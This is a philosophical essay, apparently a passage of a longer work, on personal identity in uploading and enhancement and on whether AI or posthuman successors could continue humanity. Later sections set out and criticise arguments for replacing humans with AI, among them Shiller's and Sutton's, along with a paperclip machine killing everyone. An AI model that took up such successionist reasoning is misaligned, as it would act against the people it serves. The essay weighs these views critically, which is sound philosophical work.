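Eric Olson and some other philosophers reject this approach because they think each of us is an animal. They argue that wherever a person is sitting, there is also a human animal with a working brain, and that animal can think. If the person were not the animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair. On their view, an animal lasts as long as its biological life continues. So an enhanced human (case A) survives any change of memory or motive that leaves the organism alive, and nobody survives uploading, because a scan doesn't move an animal into a computer. Bernal's brain in a cylinder is harder to classify, since it isn't obvious that a brain on life support is an animal.

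If this is right, keeping one's motives has nothing to do with staying alive. That seems odd only if we assume that staying alive is what matters. Someone could agree with Olson that the animal dies in the scanner and with Parfit that the emulation has most of what mattered. If the animal view is correct, a person who uploads won't survive, but how much she should mind is a separate question.

Transhumanists more often think of a person as a pattern, which a computer could carry as well as a brain. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that this view conflicts with the wish to become posthuman. People have that wish because they want to be there to enjoy it, which according to the paper makes sense only on the ordinary, intuitive view of identity. Transhumanists defend uploading by saying that identity is just a matter of patterns, but if Parfit is right, that makes personal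 survival matter much less than they supposed.

A transhumanist could accept Parfit's conclusion and want the upload to exist for the same reasons she wants to exist next year. Those reasons apply well to a faithful copy but poorly to a mind a thousand years further on, with which she has few direct links. Transhumanists are often most excited about that later mind, but she would have to value it as people value their descendants.

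Susan Schneider also objects to treating a person as a pattern. One problem is that a pattern can have many copies. If two emulations have exactly my pattern, they can't both be me, so having my pattern isn't enough to be me. A possible reply is that I am the pattern itself, just as a novel is distinct from its printed copies. Parfit shows that this would be strange, because a pattern in that sense is an abstract thing, like a number. It would survive the destruction of the universe and couldn't love anybody.

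He thinks love could transfer to a copy, though, if there were only one. If everybody got a new body each year, a husband should go on loving his wife's replica, because she would remember their life together and carry it on. If there were fifty replicas of Greta Garbo, loving them as a type would be quite different from loving a person, and an admirer who got to know one of them would soon prefer her to the others.

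Gradual replacement makes uploading look more like survival. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron with an electronic part that does the same job, and then another, until none of the original brain is left. The patient talks to them throughout and notices no change. It seems absurd to say that replacing a single neuron killed her. The finished brain might run exactly the same program as an emulation made from a scan, so she may survive a scan too. David Chalmers discusses both this argument and an opposing one. If the scan leaves the original person unharmed, the upload seems to be someone else, and it is not clear why destroying the original should change that.

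The argument from single neurons has the same form as the argument that removing one grain never destroys a heap, so it can't show by itself that the patient survives to the end. It is better than most arguments of that form because her memories and motives stay the same throughout, whereas in the Combined Spectrum they are gradually lost. Parfit also distinguishes a long series of small repairs from one large replacement. A wooden ship that stays afloat for fifty years while workers replace each plank has an unbroken physical history, unlike a ship built at once from new wood. Someone who cares about physical history therefore has a reason to prefer the slow method, though on Parfit's view that preference deserves little weight.

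The table sets out what each view implies.

| View | A. Enhanced human | B. Faithful emulation | C. Emulation, copied and edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is an animal | Survives while the organism lives | Doesn't survive | Doesn't survive |
| Enough of the same brain must survive | Survives if the changes leave enough of it | Doesn't survive | Doesn't survive |
| Continuity with its normal cause | Survives, unless unwanted tampering has radically changed her character | Doesn't survive | Doesn't survive |
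| Continuity with any reliable cause | Survives | Survives if the original is gone and there is one copy | Survives editing in small steps, but not copying |
| Relation R matters, not identity | Keeps what matters to the extent that links remain | About as good as ordinary survival | Each copy has what matters at first, then less as links disappear |

### What people's judgments can show

Much of this argument relies on how people react to imaginary cases, and some philosophers distrust the method. W. V. Quine complained that it assumes words have more meaning than our past needs gave them. The phrase "same person" developed among creatures who don't divide, fuse or run on two computers, so perhaps it has no settled meaning for creatures who do.

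Parfit (1982) replies that we have beliefs about such cases even if our words don't extend to them. Most people faced with the scanner feel sure that the traveller either will or won't wake up on Mars. This shows they already believe that their identity must be all or nothing, a belief he thinks is false. He uses their reactions as evidence of what people think a person is, then asks whether anything in the world fits that description.

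A poll on uploading would have the same limits. If nine in ten people said that an emulation of their mother was their mother, we would learn a good deal about their concept of a person, and probably about how they would treat the emulation, but not whether their mother had survived. Parfit would say that there was nothing further to learn once we knew all the links between the mother and the emulation. Olson would disagree, and would say that the nine were wrong.

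Polls would also need careful wording. After an accident, relatives may say that a man is no longer the same person, but they usually mean that his character has changed, and they go on visiting him. A researcher would be wrong to count this as a report that he had died. If an operation had removed only his kindness, his relatives might say the same thing even more strongly, but they could be mourning his kindness without believing that someone else had taken his place.

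The emulation's own opinion is no better as evidence. In the Mars story, the traveller overcomes his nerves by remembering that his wife has often used the machine and is fine. But a replica would feel and say exactly the same things whether or not the original had died. If an emulation woke up and said the procedure had worked, the engineers would learn only that the copy was accurate.

### Surviving without wanting the same things

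In Relation R, a desire is one psychological link among thousands, so losing a desire weakens the relation no more than losing an equally simple memory. Few people would weigh their affections that way, and Parfit doesn't either. He thinks a future person's value to us depends both on how closely we are connected to them and on what we think of their features. If hypnosis rid a man of laziness, untidiness, nicotine addiction, a fear of flying and all his memories of a wretched life, he would be glad of the change even though he had lost many links.

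Parfit imagines a man whose life has meaning only because of the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner. He is about to fuse with a Conservative who hates Wagner. Their opposed desires would cancel out, and the single person who woke up would be a tone-deaf floating voter. Parfit says the socialist might regard this as nearly as bad as death. For somebody else, a fusion that involved just as much change might be better than ordinary survival.

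This is why he rejects the view that only continuity matters. A man could stop loving everyone he loves without any break in continuity, but he would greatly regret the prospect, because he cares about certain people and aims and wants to go on caring. Most of us also want our lives to have some unity, which a series of enthusiasms with nothing in common wouldn't provide, however smoothly each led to the next.

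In "The Makropulos Case", an essay on immortality, Williams set two conditions for a long future to be worth wanting. The future person must be me, and that person's state must suit the aims I have now in wanting to live. An emulation can fail either condition. A perfect copy of a woman who loves her garden, running in a virtual garden, fits her aims very well, but on the animal view it isn't her. The father who no longer loves his daughter is probably still the same man, but he fails the second condition if he had wanted to go on living for her sake.

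Some motives seem to matter much more than others for the condition about aims. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, says that our interest in sleep gives us no reason to remain creatures who need it. If someone lost the need, she would no longer have a reason to sleep, and nothing would be missing. He contrasts this with categorical interests, which give a person a reason not to change in ways that would remove them. Hunger seems to be like the need for sleep, at least for people who eat mainly to stop being hungry. A father's concern for his daughter is categorical, because he wants her to be well whether or not he goes on caring about her. So an emulation could lose many of its bodily appetites and still meet Williams's condition, provided that few of its deeper aims depended on them. Tomas's copy has no hormones, so whether it met the condition would depend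 on how much of his love for his wife depended on desiring her.

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he explains, and he asks her to think of the man who loses them as somebody else. In middle age he changes his mind and tells her she is free of the promise.

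Normally the person we made a promise to can release us from it. Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably believe that her husband can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists. An emulation that feared what its later edits might do could make the same arrangement with a friend. The friend would have to refuse someone with the same name and memories, who might have good reasons for the change. The friend's veto would be harder to edit away than the emulation's own resolution, but it could also bind a wiser later self to foolish instructions.

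Parfit thinks that weaker psychological connections to a past self plausibly reduce what a person owes and deserves. He imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, and suggests that he may no longer deserve punishment. An emulated fraudster could choose to run at a thousand times human speed and live more than eighty years in a month. If he lost touch with the self who committed the fraud, then on Parfit's view he might deserve little punishment only weeks after the crime. The authorities could still detain him if he remained dangerous, or to deter others, since neither reason depends on how closely he is connected to the offender. But they would have good grounds for refusing to let him choose his speed.

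### Growing into a posthuman

Bostrom asks whether becoming posthuman could be good for the person who does it. He compares an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, with Joseph Haydn. Bloggs may agree that Haydn had the better life, but he wouldn't gain by turning into Haydn, because he would have to lose all his memories, his goals and his whole personality on the way. Someone who becomes posthuman need not lose them. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if:

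- the change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it happens gradually over a long period;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
- she keeps many of her relationships and social connections;
- the change fits the story of her life and her idea of herself.

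An enhanced human could meet all seven conditions. Someone who uploads through a single destructive scan can't meet the condition that change be gradual, though she may meet the other six. A fast emulation would have trouble keeping old friends who still ran at human speed.

Bostrom doesn't insist on all seven conditions, and says we should be no stricter about technology than about emigration, a new career or a religious conversion. The conditions are also loose because, like a plain count of links, they don't specify which desires a person must keep. The father who edited away his love for his daughter chose each step himself and kept "many" of his basic desires, so he could satisfy most of the conditions and still have lost the thing he most wanted to keep.

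Bostrom's main argument is that we have all been through a similar change by growing up. An adult has vastly greater powers than she had as a baby and quite different emotions. If identity survives that, it can survive becoming posthuman. If we define identity so strictly that it doesn't, then losing it is a normal part of life and no misfortune. Walter Glannon held that a life of 200 years would be undesirable because memories and plans couldn't link its distant parts. Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects that would take him several centuries, and that old people often remember their early adulthood well. He adds that, by Glannon's reasoning, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since small children don't plan decades ahead and adults don't remember being small.

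The comparison with childhood shows that a large loss of connectedness need not be bad, but it is less convincing about motives. A baby has hardly any settled aims for the adult to abandon, whereas a woman of forty may have a marriage, a cause and people who depend on her. Parfit's Russian was already an adult, and he feared growing out of something he valued. Bostrom accepts that commitments can make becoming posthuman bad for particular people. It may be bad for Mr Bloggs, for example, if he is devoted to Mrs Bloggs and she can't bear the idea. But Bostrom regards such cases as special, and thinks most people could keep their commitments better with greater powers.

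Nicholas Agar disputes that radical enhancement would preserve what we value, and Bostrom's sketch of a posthuman life gives this worry some support. Early on, before your powers exceed the human range, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends talking about football. You make new friends who want to discuss things that now seem more important. By your 170th birthday you are playing games that no human could follow, in a language for thoughts that unenhanced people can't have. Bostrom presents these changes as improvements, and the person living through them would agree, but their old friends and earlier self might not.

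People drift away from old friends even without enhancement, and a kinder posthuman might make more effort to keep them. Bostrom says that you would feel deeper affection for those you love. Whether that affection lasted would depend on how much it relied on the two people being roughly equal and enjoying the same things. Many friendships rely heavily on both, though a parent's love for a small child hardly does.

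Someone might argue that human nature gives everyone a categorical interest in staying human. Bostrom considers two candidates for what human beings are for. The first is spreading our genes. Changing our genome would certainly frustrate that purpose, but he knows of no moral philosopher who thinks it is what makes a human life go well. The second, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is using reason, and a posthuman could do that at least as well as we can.

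### Counting minds by their goals

We can trace Parfit's psychological links only if we can tell which memories and traits belong to one mind. This would be very hard with software minds that freely swapped memories and skills. Bostrom suggests that continuity of goals might be a key aspect of survival for such minds. On this view, a mind could replace its memories, personality and hardware and still survive in the sense that mattered to it, as long as something kept pursuing its final goals.

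The young Russian talks about himself in a similar way when he asks his wife to think that he has ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. But as a general account of survival, this view has strange results. Two sand-counting machines that had never been in contact would be parts of one survivor if both had the goal of getting the same sand counted. A woman who lost her religious faith, and with it the aim she had organised her life around, would have died, even though she remembered everything and still had the same family.

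The suggestion fits case E better than it fits any emulation. The machine wants only the count, and it would give up its memories or its hardware for a faster count. People have many final goals, often vague, and for most people staying alive is one of them. An emulated mother might be relieved to hear that someone would always look after her son, but she would still want to do it herself.

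## When a successor counts as humanity continuing, and whether that matters

Everyone born before 1900 is dead, and humanity has continued. So the successors in cases A to E might continue humanity even if none of them is the same person as anyone alive today. That depends on what "humanity" means, and philosophers who write about extinction disagree about its meaning.

### Nature, lineage and values

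To count as humanity continuing, a successor might have to be the same kind of creature as we are, descend from us by an unbroken lineage, or share our values.

The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a population whose members breed with one another but not with outsiders. Nicholas Agar applies this definition to enhancement, so that enhanced people would become posthuman when they could no longer have children with everyone else. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, David Roden (2013) objects that moving genes between species in a laboratory could make breeding barriers matter much less, and that the test doesn't work for anything that reproduces without sex. The test doesn't distinguish a faithful emulation of a human mind from a sand-counting machine, because neither breeds.

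Belonging to the species may not be enough either. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, imagines three disasters that leave some members of *Homo sapiens* alive. In one, a single man and woman survive but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the last, everybody lives a wretched life, perhaps under a brutal world government. She thinks humanity has ended in all three, and concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Her verdict on the virus is persuasive, but her verdict on the wretched world is more doubtful. People in a famine or a labour camp are still part of humanity, and we would more naturally say that humanity was suffering than that it had ended.

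Lineage seems simpler, but genetic descent alone leaves out what each generation teaches the next. Finneron-Burns discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, not knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick says the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If so, what parents and teachers pass on is part of the lineage too. Finneron-Burns also compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die. The comparison shows a weakness in the lineage criterion. If foresters replaced every fallen oak with a pine, the forest would continue, but anyone who had loved the oaks would have lost them.

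Shared values alone are not enough to make a successor a continuation of humanity. If aliens in another galaxy happened to love music and fairness as we do, humanity would not be continuing there. Most writers who would accept non-human successors therefore combine values, or something close to them, with descent. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. Toby Ord would include new kinds of moral agents if we gave rise to them. Bostrom uses a looser definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life". Taken literally, that would include intelligent octopuses that evolved long after we had died out, even though we would have had no part in producing them.

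| Case | Shared nature | Unbroken lineage | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Enhanced human | Yes, at least until the changes go very far | Yes | Mostly, unless people edit their motives |
| B. Faithful emulation | In its way of thinking, but not in its body | Yes, by copying | Yes, if the copy is accurate |
| C. Emulation, copied and edited | Less with each change | Yes, in many branches | At first; later it depends on editing and competition |
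| D. Mind trained on human records | No, apart from some resemblance in thought | Yes, through culture and engineering | Disputed |
| E. Sand-counting machine | No | Yes, through engineering | No |

All five cases get a yes in the lineage column, because they all descend from us if technical descent counts. Lineage can therefore exclude the aliens, but it can't distinguish an emulated grandmother from the sand counter. The other two criteria conflict most sharply over the grandmother. She loves everyone she used to love, but she has no human body, and Finneron-Burns holds that humanity would end if emulations replaced us all. The reverse is possible in case A, where people could keep human bodies but edit away most of what their ancestors cared about.

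### Extinction with someone left over

These disagreements affect what counts as human extinction. Torres, who predicted wars between space colonies, distinguishes at least six kinds in the book *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an article for Salon, explains the three that matter most for successors:

- Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever.
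- Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens if we have successors but they lack something that successors ought to have.

Suppose genetic engineers create a new species over a generation or two, and the last unmodified people later die out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the new species is a successor. If a machine built to make paperclips kills everyone, that isn't final extinction either, because the machine is also a successor. But it would be normative extinction for anyone who thinks a successor should do more than make paperclips.

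Terminal and final extinction are matters of fact, at least once we agree on what a species is. Normative extinction depends on the standard we apply, so two people can agree about everything that happens and still disagree about whether it has occurred. For example, many transhumanists would consider a world of happy emulations a triumph, while Finneron-Burns would consider it the end of humanity.

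Torres accuses transhumanists and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the very long-term future, of caring only about final and normative extinction. Some evidence supports this. Ord has written that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander most of its potential, and Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. But someone can accept the end of the species in some circumstances and still be horrified by most ways of bringing it about. Torres (2025) allows for this in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, Torres says, a machine that killed us all might leave "humanity" in existence, but it would still have caused a horrible catastrophe, closer to genocide than to extinction.

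That later paper distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct involves suffering or early death, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is also bad, either in itself or because of what it prevents. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held such a view, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if we no longer existed, though most people who think so would forbid killing anyone to bring this about.

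How much a successor resembles us matters mainly to people with further-loss views. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, would ask whether the last humans suffered or died early, and the successor's character would not change the answer. A further-loss theorist has to ask what has been lost. Almost any curious successor could continue our unfinished science, but far fewer could make up for the loss of friendship and jokes.

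### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden doubts that there is a human essence, a set of properties that nothing could lack and still be human, because biologists explain how species arise without mentioning essences. He therefore doesn't use a list of traits that all humans share to decide whether a successor continues humanity. Many philosophers of biology regard a species as one scattered individual with a history, and its members as parts of it. Roden treats humanity in a similar way, but its parts include more than the members of the species.

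He calls the larger individual the Wide Human. It consists of people and the languages, legal codes, cities and computer networks they live among. The parts depend on one another. A financial market needs people much as an animal needs its organs, and people can calculate with very large numbers only because their culture has given them numerals and long division. Technology has even changed our bodies. For example, dairy farming made it an advantage for adults to digest milk, and genes for doing so spread. Anything that depends on this system and contributes to it, including a toothbrush or a pet pig, is human in the wide sense.

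Next he defines descent so that it can pass through any kind of technology. An entity is a wide descendant of humans if a technically mediated process produced it and the cause was either:

1. a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or both, or
2. another wide descendant.

The second clause lets the definition apply repeatedly. If engineers build a machine that designs a second, and the second designs a third, all three are wide descendants.

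The last step is disconnection. A wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical alteration has enabled it to leave the Wide Human and act independently. Its own wide descendants are posthuman too. Roden (2018) adds in *Disconnection at the Limit* that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise an abandoned ship would become posthuman when people stopped using it.

This differs from the usual sense of "posthuman", which requires capacities far beyond ours. Roden avoids that requirement because a successor might gain some abilities and lose others. One example is the Borg in *Star Trek*, who are formidable as a collective although each member has lost the power to reflect and decide. He also imagines people who share thoughts directly, in a rich form that doesn't use language, until they no longer have beliefs or desires that a sentence could express. Neither change would obviously be an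 enhancement.

The thesis divides the five cases differently from all three criteria. An emulation that is exactly like its progenitor but lives on an asteroid, with its own power supply and factories, would be posthuman. A sand counter that still needed engineers to repair it would belong to the Wide Human, like the toothbrush. Today's AI systems also belong to it, because people build their chips and supply their electricity. Disconnection can also be gradual, as when one species splits from another.

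So the thesis is a better guide to when successors stop needing us than to whether humanity continues in them. If biological humans died out and emulations went on running the cities, courts and universities, one could say either that the emulations had left the Wide Human or that the Wide Human had survived and replaced some of its parts. The thesis doesn't settle which. In the 2018 paper, Roden accepts that it provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened.

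### Whether every mind must be something like ours

The disconnection thesis does not specify what posthuman minds would be like. Some philosophers think we can know a little about them in advance, because any mind must meet certain conditions. If they are right, even the strangest successor would resemble us in those respects.

One proposed condition concerns agency. Daryl Wennemann, following Kant, holds that a true agent is a person, who can respond to reasons and see itself as a member of a community with shared rules. On this view, a posthuman agent might have an unusual body and habits, but it would still be social and would probably have a language.

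In a related argument, the philosopher Donald Davidson claimed that to believe something, you have to understand that you could be mistaken. That requires understanding that other people might hold true or false beliefs about the same thing, which you can do only if you already share a language with them. If he is right, a mind whose thoughts nobody could ever translate would not have beliefs.

The third condition concerns time. We seem to experience time as a flow from the present into an open future. Phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience from the inside, have argued that without this flow nobody could experience lasting objects or a world.

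Roden doubts all three. Against Wennemann, he suggests that an agent needs only to maintain itself and make use of its surroundings, which many animals do without being subject to any rules. He also finds a gap in theories that explain agency by participation in social practices. These theories must explain what makes some behaviour a practice, and he thinks the most plausible answer is that a competent interpreter would judge it to be one. But the interpreter is also an agent, whose own agency the theory leaves unexplained.

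Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, argues that having an experience doesn't tell us much about its structure. Time feels continuous, but to find out whether the experience really is continuous, we would have to examine it at ever finer scales. Our attention and memory aren't precise enough for that, just as we can't remember very small differences of colour. Reflection on our own experience is therefore a poor basis for claims about every possible mind. Roden also cites Thomas Metzinger's view that our sense of being a self in a present moment depends on having senses and limbs joined in one body. A swarm of small machines might have experiences that belonged to no self. Roden points out that Kant allowed that there could be minds that know things without our forms of space and time.

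For interpretability, Roden invents a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make changes as fine as it likes to its own body and still be able to make more. His argument has four steps:

1. Mental states depend on physical states, but nobody can work out the one from the other.
2. So before altering itself, the agent can't work out what it will believe or want afterwards, or whether the change will delete some belief.
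3. So the ideas of belief and desire are useless to it for managing itself.
4. We understand one another by means of those ideas, so we could not understand it.

The third step seems too quick. A forecaster who can't deduce tomorrow's weather from physics can still learn which clouds bring rain, and a hyperplastic agent could test each change on a copy and see what the copy did. If it wanted anything and had no way to predict the results, it would have a strong reason to leave itself alone, because any change might destroy what it wanted. Roden says the example is an ideal limit and may not be possible in a world like ours. He offers it as a warning against assuming that our idea of agency applies everywhere, and it serves that purpose reasonably well.

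Roden has not always put the point so strongly. In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he replies to Davidson that posthumans might be interpretable in principle, but not necessarily by us. In 2013 he argued that there are no grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle. The technology that produced them might also produce go-betweens, such as minds that could think both in sentences and in the way posthumans do.

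The proposed limits may not hold for every possible mind, but they may still hold for the successors people are most likely to make. A faithful emulation would begin with our sense of time and with beliefs we could express. A mind trained on human records learns from sentences, though what happens inside it may be much harder to interpret than what it writes. Even the sand counter must keep track of which grains it has already counted, so it has to represent before and after, whether or not it feels time passing.

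If some successors could be as strange as Roden thinks, we have a practical problem he calls the posthuman impasse. Our technology might create such beings, so it would be irresponsible to ignore them, but we may be unable to judge whether their lives would be good. Roden answers that we could judge them once they existed, and concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves.

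Roden admits that some disconnections would be disastrous. But he argues that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly everything, including giving up a technology, and that evidence of a particular danger won't appear until the technology is nearly ready. This is a good reply to the strictest form of caution. But learning by experiment is useful only if somebody can act on the result, and the experimenters might not survive a bad disconnection. Becoming slightly posthuman, and reversibly, would be much easier to defend on his own grounds.

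### The case for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) goes further than Roden. Shiller calls his argument speculative. Judging by the passages that Torres and Finneron-Burns quote, it has roughly this form:

1. If we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. Artificial creatures could have significantly better lives than humans.
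3. The resources that humans use could support those creatures instead.
4. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Many people would accept the first premise of Shiller's argument when they think about climate or public debt. But they may be thinking of making life better for whoever comes next, while the argument depends on the claim that we can improve the future by changing who lives in it. Total utilitarians accept that claim because they want the greatest sum of well-being, regardless of whose it is. Others think nobody is worse off for never having existed, so the artificial creatures would have no complaint if we didn't make them.

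People alive now may also lose a lot, even if nobody dies early. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last, and that people who knew they were the last generation would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. How much they despaired might depend on what was replacing them. A composer with no future human audience might take comfort in successors who loved music, but little in machines that counted sand. So the more our successors resembled us, the less we would lose, which would be a reason to prefer successors fairly like ourselves.

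The second premise has some support. Finneron-Burns, who rejects replacement, grants that emulations or conscious machines might live longer than we do, without disease or physical pain and with more leisure. But she is describing what technology would allow, whereas Hanson expects most emulations to earn barely enough to keep running, and Bostrom fears that competition would leave no leisure at all. A defender of replacement has to show that the lives that survived such competition would be good ones.

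The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. If artificial creatures would make better use of most resources, that is a reason to give them most resources, but humans could still keep one planet or continent. Only someone who thinks we must produce the best possible total has to object to that.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues more from kinship than from totals. He compares AI systems to children, whom we don't try to control like machines: "We guide them, teach them, but ultimately, they grow into their own beings." Moravec had already called such machines "mind children". The comparison partly fits minds trained on human records, which learn from us much as children do. But children inherit a human nature as well as an education, and this makes it fairly safe to let them become independent. Parents also don't usually have to die for their children to flourish.

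Daniel Faggella, another defender of succession, looks forward to an intelligence "above man as man is above rodents". He implicitly assumes that a greater mind deserves the future more than a lesser one. But hardly anyone thinks our superiority to mice means they should disappear. And if "above" only means more capable, a mind could be far above us and still want nothing except paperclips.

Some defences of succession don't depend on maximising anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* rejects any theory on which a uniform cloud of gas could be the best possible future, but points out that someone could prefer to replace every human with a copy of one particular AI model because they thought that model worth having. This view is harder to dismiss as a miscalculation, but its defenders still have to explain why the model's merits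 are a reason to remove anyone else.

### The case for resemblance

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile" (2009) gives the best-known argument that successors must inherit our values in detail. It has three main premises: human values have many parts, some of those parts are so important that a future shaped without even one of them could be almost worthless, and a mind won't acquire them merely by being intelligent. In his example, a mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

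The third premise is well supported for machines designed from scratch, but less so for minds that learn from human writing. The second premise is true of some values and not of others. A future without jealousy would not be worthless, and Moravec's uploaded people postpone boredom to think for longer without ending up repeating one thought. The boredom example also depends on a mind that pursues its values as far as possible. If thousands of successors each lacked a different part of our values, perhaps none could impose its omission on everyone. The argument is strongest against handing the future to one very powerful mind, and weaker against a varied population that has drifted a little from us.

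It also assumes that we should judge the future by our own standards. Bernard Williams defended something like this assumption in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). As Finneron-Burns uses his argument, whether humans or robots write the symphonies makes no difference from the point of view of the universe, but it makes a difference to us. We don't have to justify our preference from the universe's point of view, just as a woman who saves her brother from a fire before saving a stranger doesn't have to prove that he is the better man.

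Critics reply that racists could defend partiality towards their own race in the same way. The comparison shows that some partiality is unacceptable, but not that all partiality is wrong or that an impartial observer would let humans be replaced. A person can prefer that humans continue and still think it wrong to mistreat a conscious machine. Partiality permits us to favour our own side when the two sides' interests conflict, and most people accept favouring their own family in this way.

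A harder problem for Williams's side is defining who "we" are. Finneron-Burns ties kinship to species, and concludes that a world of intelligent machines without humans would be no better than human extinction. But a man who talks every week with an emulation of his mother may feel more kinship with her than with a distant stranger. Partiality needs no further justification, so it gives no basis for calling his attachment mistaken. If enough people came to feel as he does, the same argument would support counting emulations among "us".

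### Why succession appeals

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) asks why people come to welcome humanity's replacement by AI, and mostly leaves aside whether they are right. He expects the view to spread because it relieves an inner conflict. Many people who build powerful AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they want to think of themselves as good. Others dread becoming obsolete or being on the losing side of history. Seeing replacement as a noble next step lets the builders think of themselves as heroes and removes the need to grieve.

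Kulveit thinks people assemble the view from already popular ideas. Some, such as guilt about the environment, make humanity look bad. Others make the successor look deserving, such as extending the struggle against racism to machines. Claims that history is moving in one direction make the outcome seem inevitable. He observes that every genocidal ideology has made such a claim.

Several readers objected to this method. One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argued that it could explain almost any belief, including the belief that AI is dangerous. That belief might appeal to people because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. Explaining a belief by the comfort it gives can also become a way to avoid arguing with it. Kulveit replied that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything, and that almost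 no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses.

The readers are right that a comforting belief may be true. Shiller, a philosopher, defends a form of replacement, and his premises need answers whatever anyone's motives are. Kulveit's explanation is still a reason for suspicion, particularly when someone who would profit from building a successor finds the case for it convincing. It applies to the other side too, since people who would be replaced also have a motive for believing that they shouldn't be.

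His direct arguments, in an appendix, are stronger. He says defenders often move between claiming that some kind of succession might one day be good and claiming that the kind we are likely to get if nobody prevents it would be good. The first claim is easy to accept but doesn't support the second. He also thinks humans could become much wiser, individually or together, so any decision to hand over the future should be left to those wiser people. Since we don't understand consciousness or value well, replacing humanity might destroy something we can't yet describe, and we could not undo it. Finally, most people want their children to inherit the world, so succession would probably require force or trickery.

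Together, these arguments support delaying succession, but none rules it out for ever. They are weaker in case A, where each generation could decide how far to change its own children and the next could stop making changes. That safeguard could fail in the same way as the father's small edits to his affection for his daughter.

### Our motives, good motives and consciousness

People who say a successor must be like us may want it to have our motives, to have motives worth having (whether or not they are ours), or to be conscious. A successor could have one of these without the others.

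Hardly anyone who thinks about it wants successors to have all our motives. Few people would miss jealousy, and Pearce would remove our hostility towards other groups. Even Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the indispensable values survive, though he thinks these are many and complex. Wanting successors to keep our own motives makes most sense when those motives are attachments to particular people or things. If I want somebody to go on caring for my grandchildren, a successor that cares about some other worthy cause wouldn't satisfy me.

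More kinds of successor would count if the test were whether their motives were worth having. Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would extend the word "humanity" to new beings that we gave rise to if they also responded to moral reasons. A machine that had never felt hunger or lust could qualify if it cared about justice or loved discovery. But at present only humans can judge which motives are worth having, and they may recognise good motives mainly by their likeness to the better human ones. Roden worries that they would overlook good motives unlike any of ours.

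Whether a successor is conscious is a separate question from what motivates it. Torres describes two worlds that look the same, with people playing music and drinking in bars, but in one of them nobody feels anything. Most of the writers Torres criticises would call that world worthless, much as Bostrom did his economy of mindless modules. Its inhabitants behave as though they had all our motives, so on this view the right motives, in the sense of what moves a creature to act, would not be enough to give a world value. Consciousness isn't obviously enough either. If the sand counter felt a small thrill at every grain, someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters should be content to fill the galaxy with such machines. Most other people would think that too much else we value had been lost.

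Consciousness is the hardest of the three to check, because an emulation would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. If Seth is right that only living organisms are conscious, a faithful emulation would feel nothing even though it had all our motives, whereas a heavily modified human who had lost half of them would still feel the rest.
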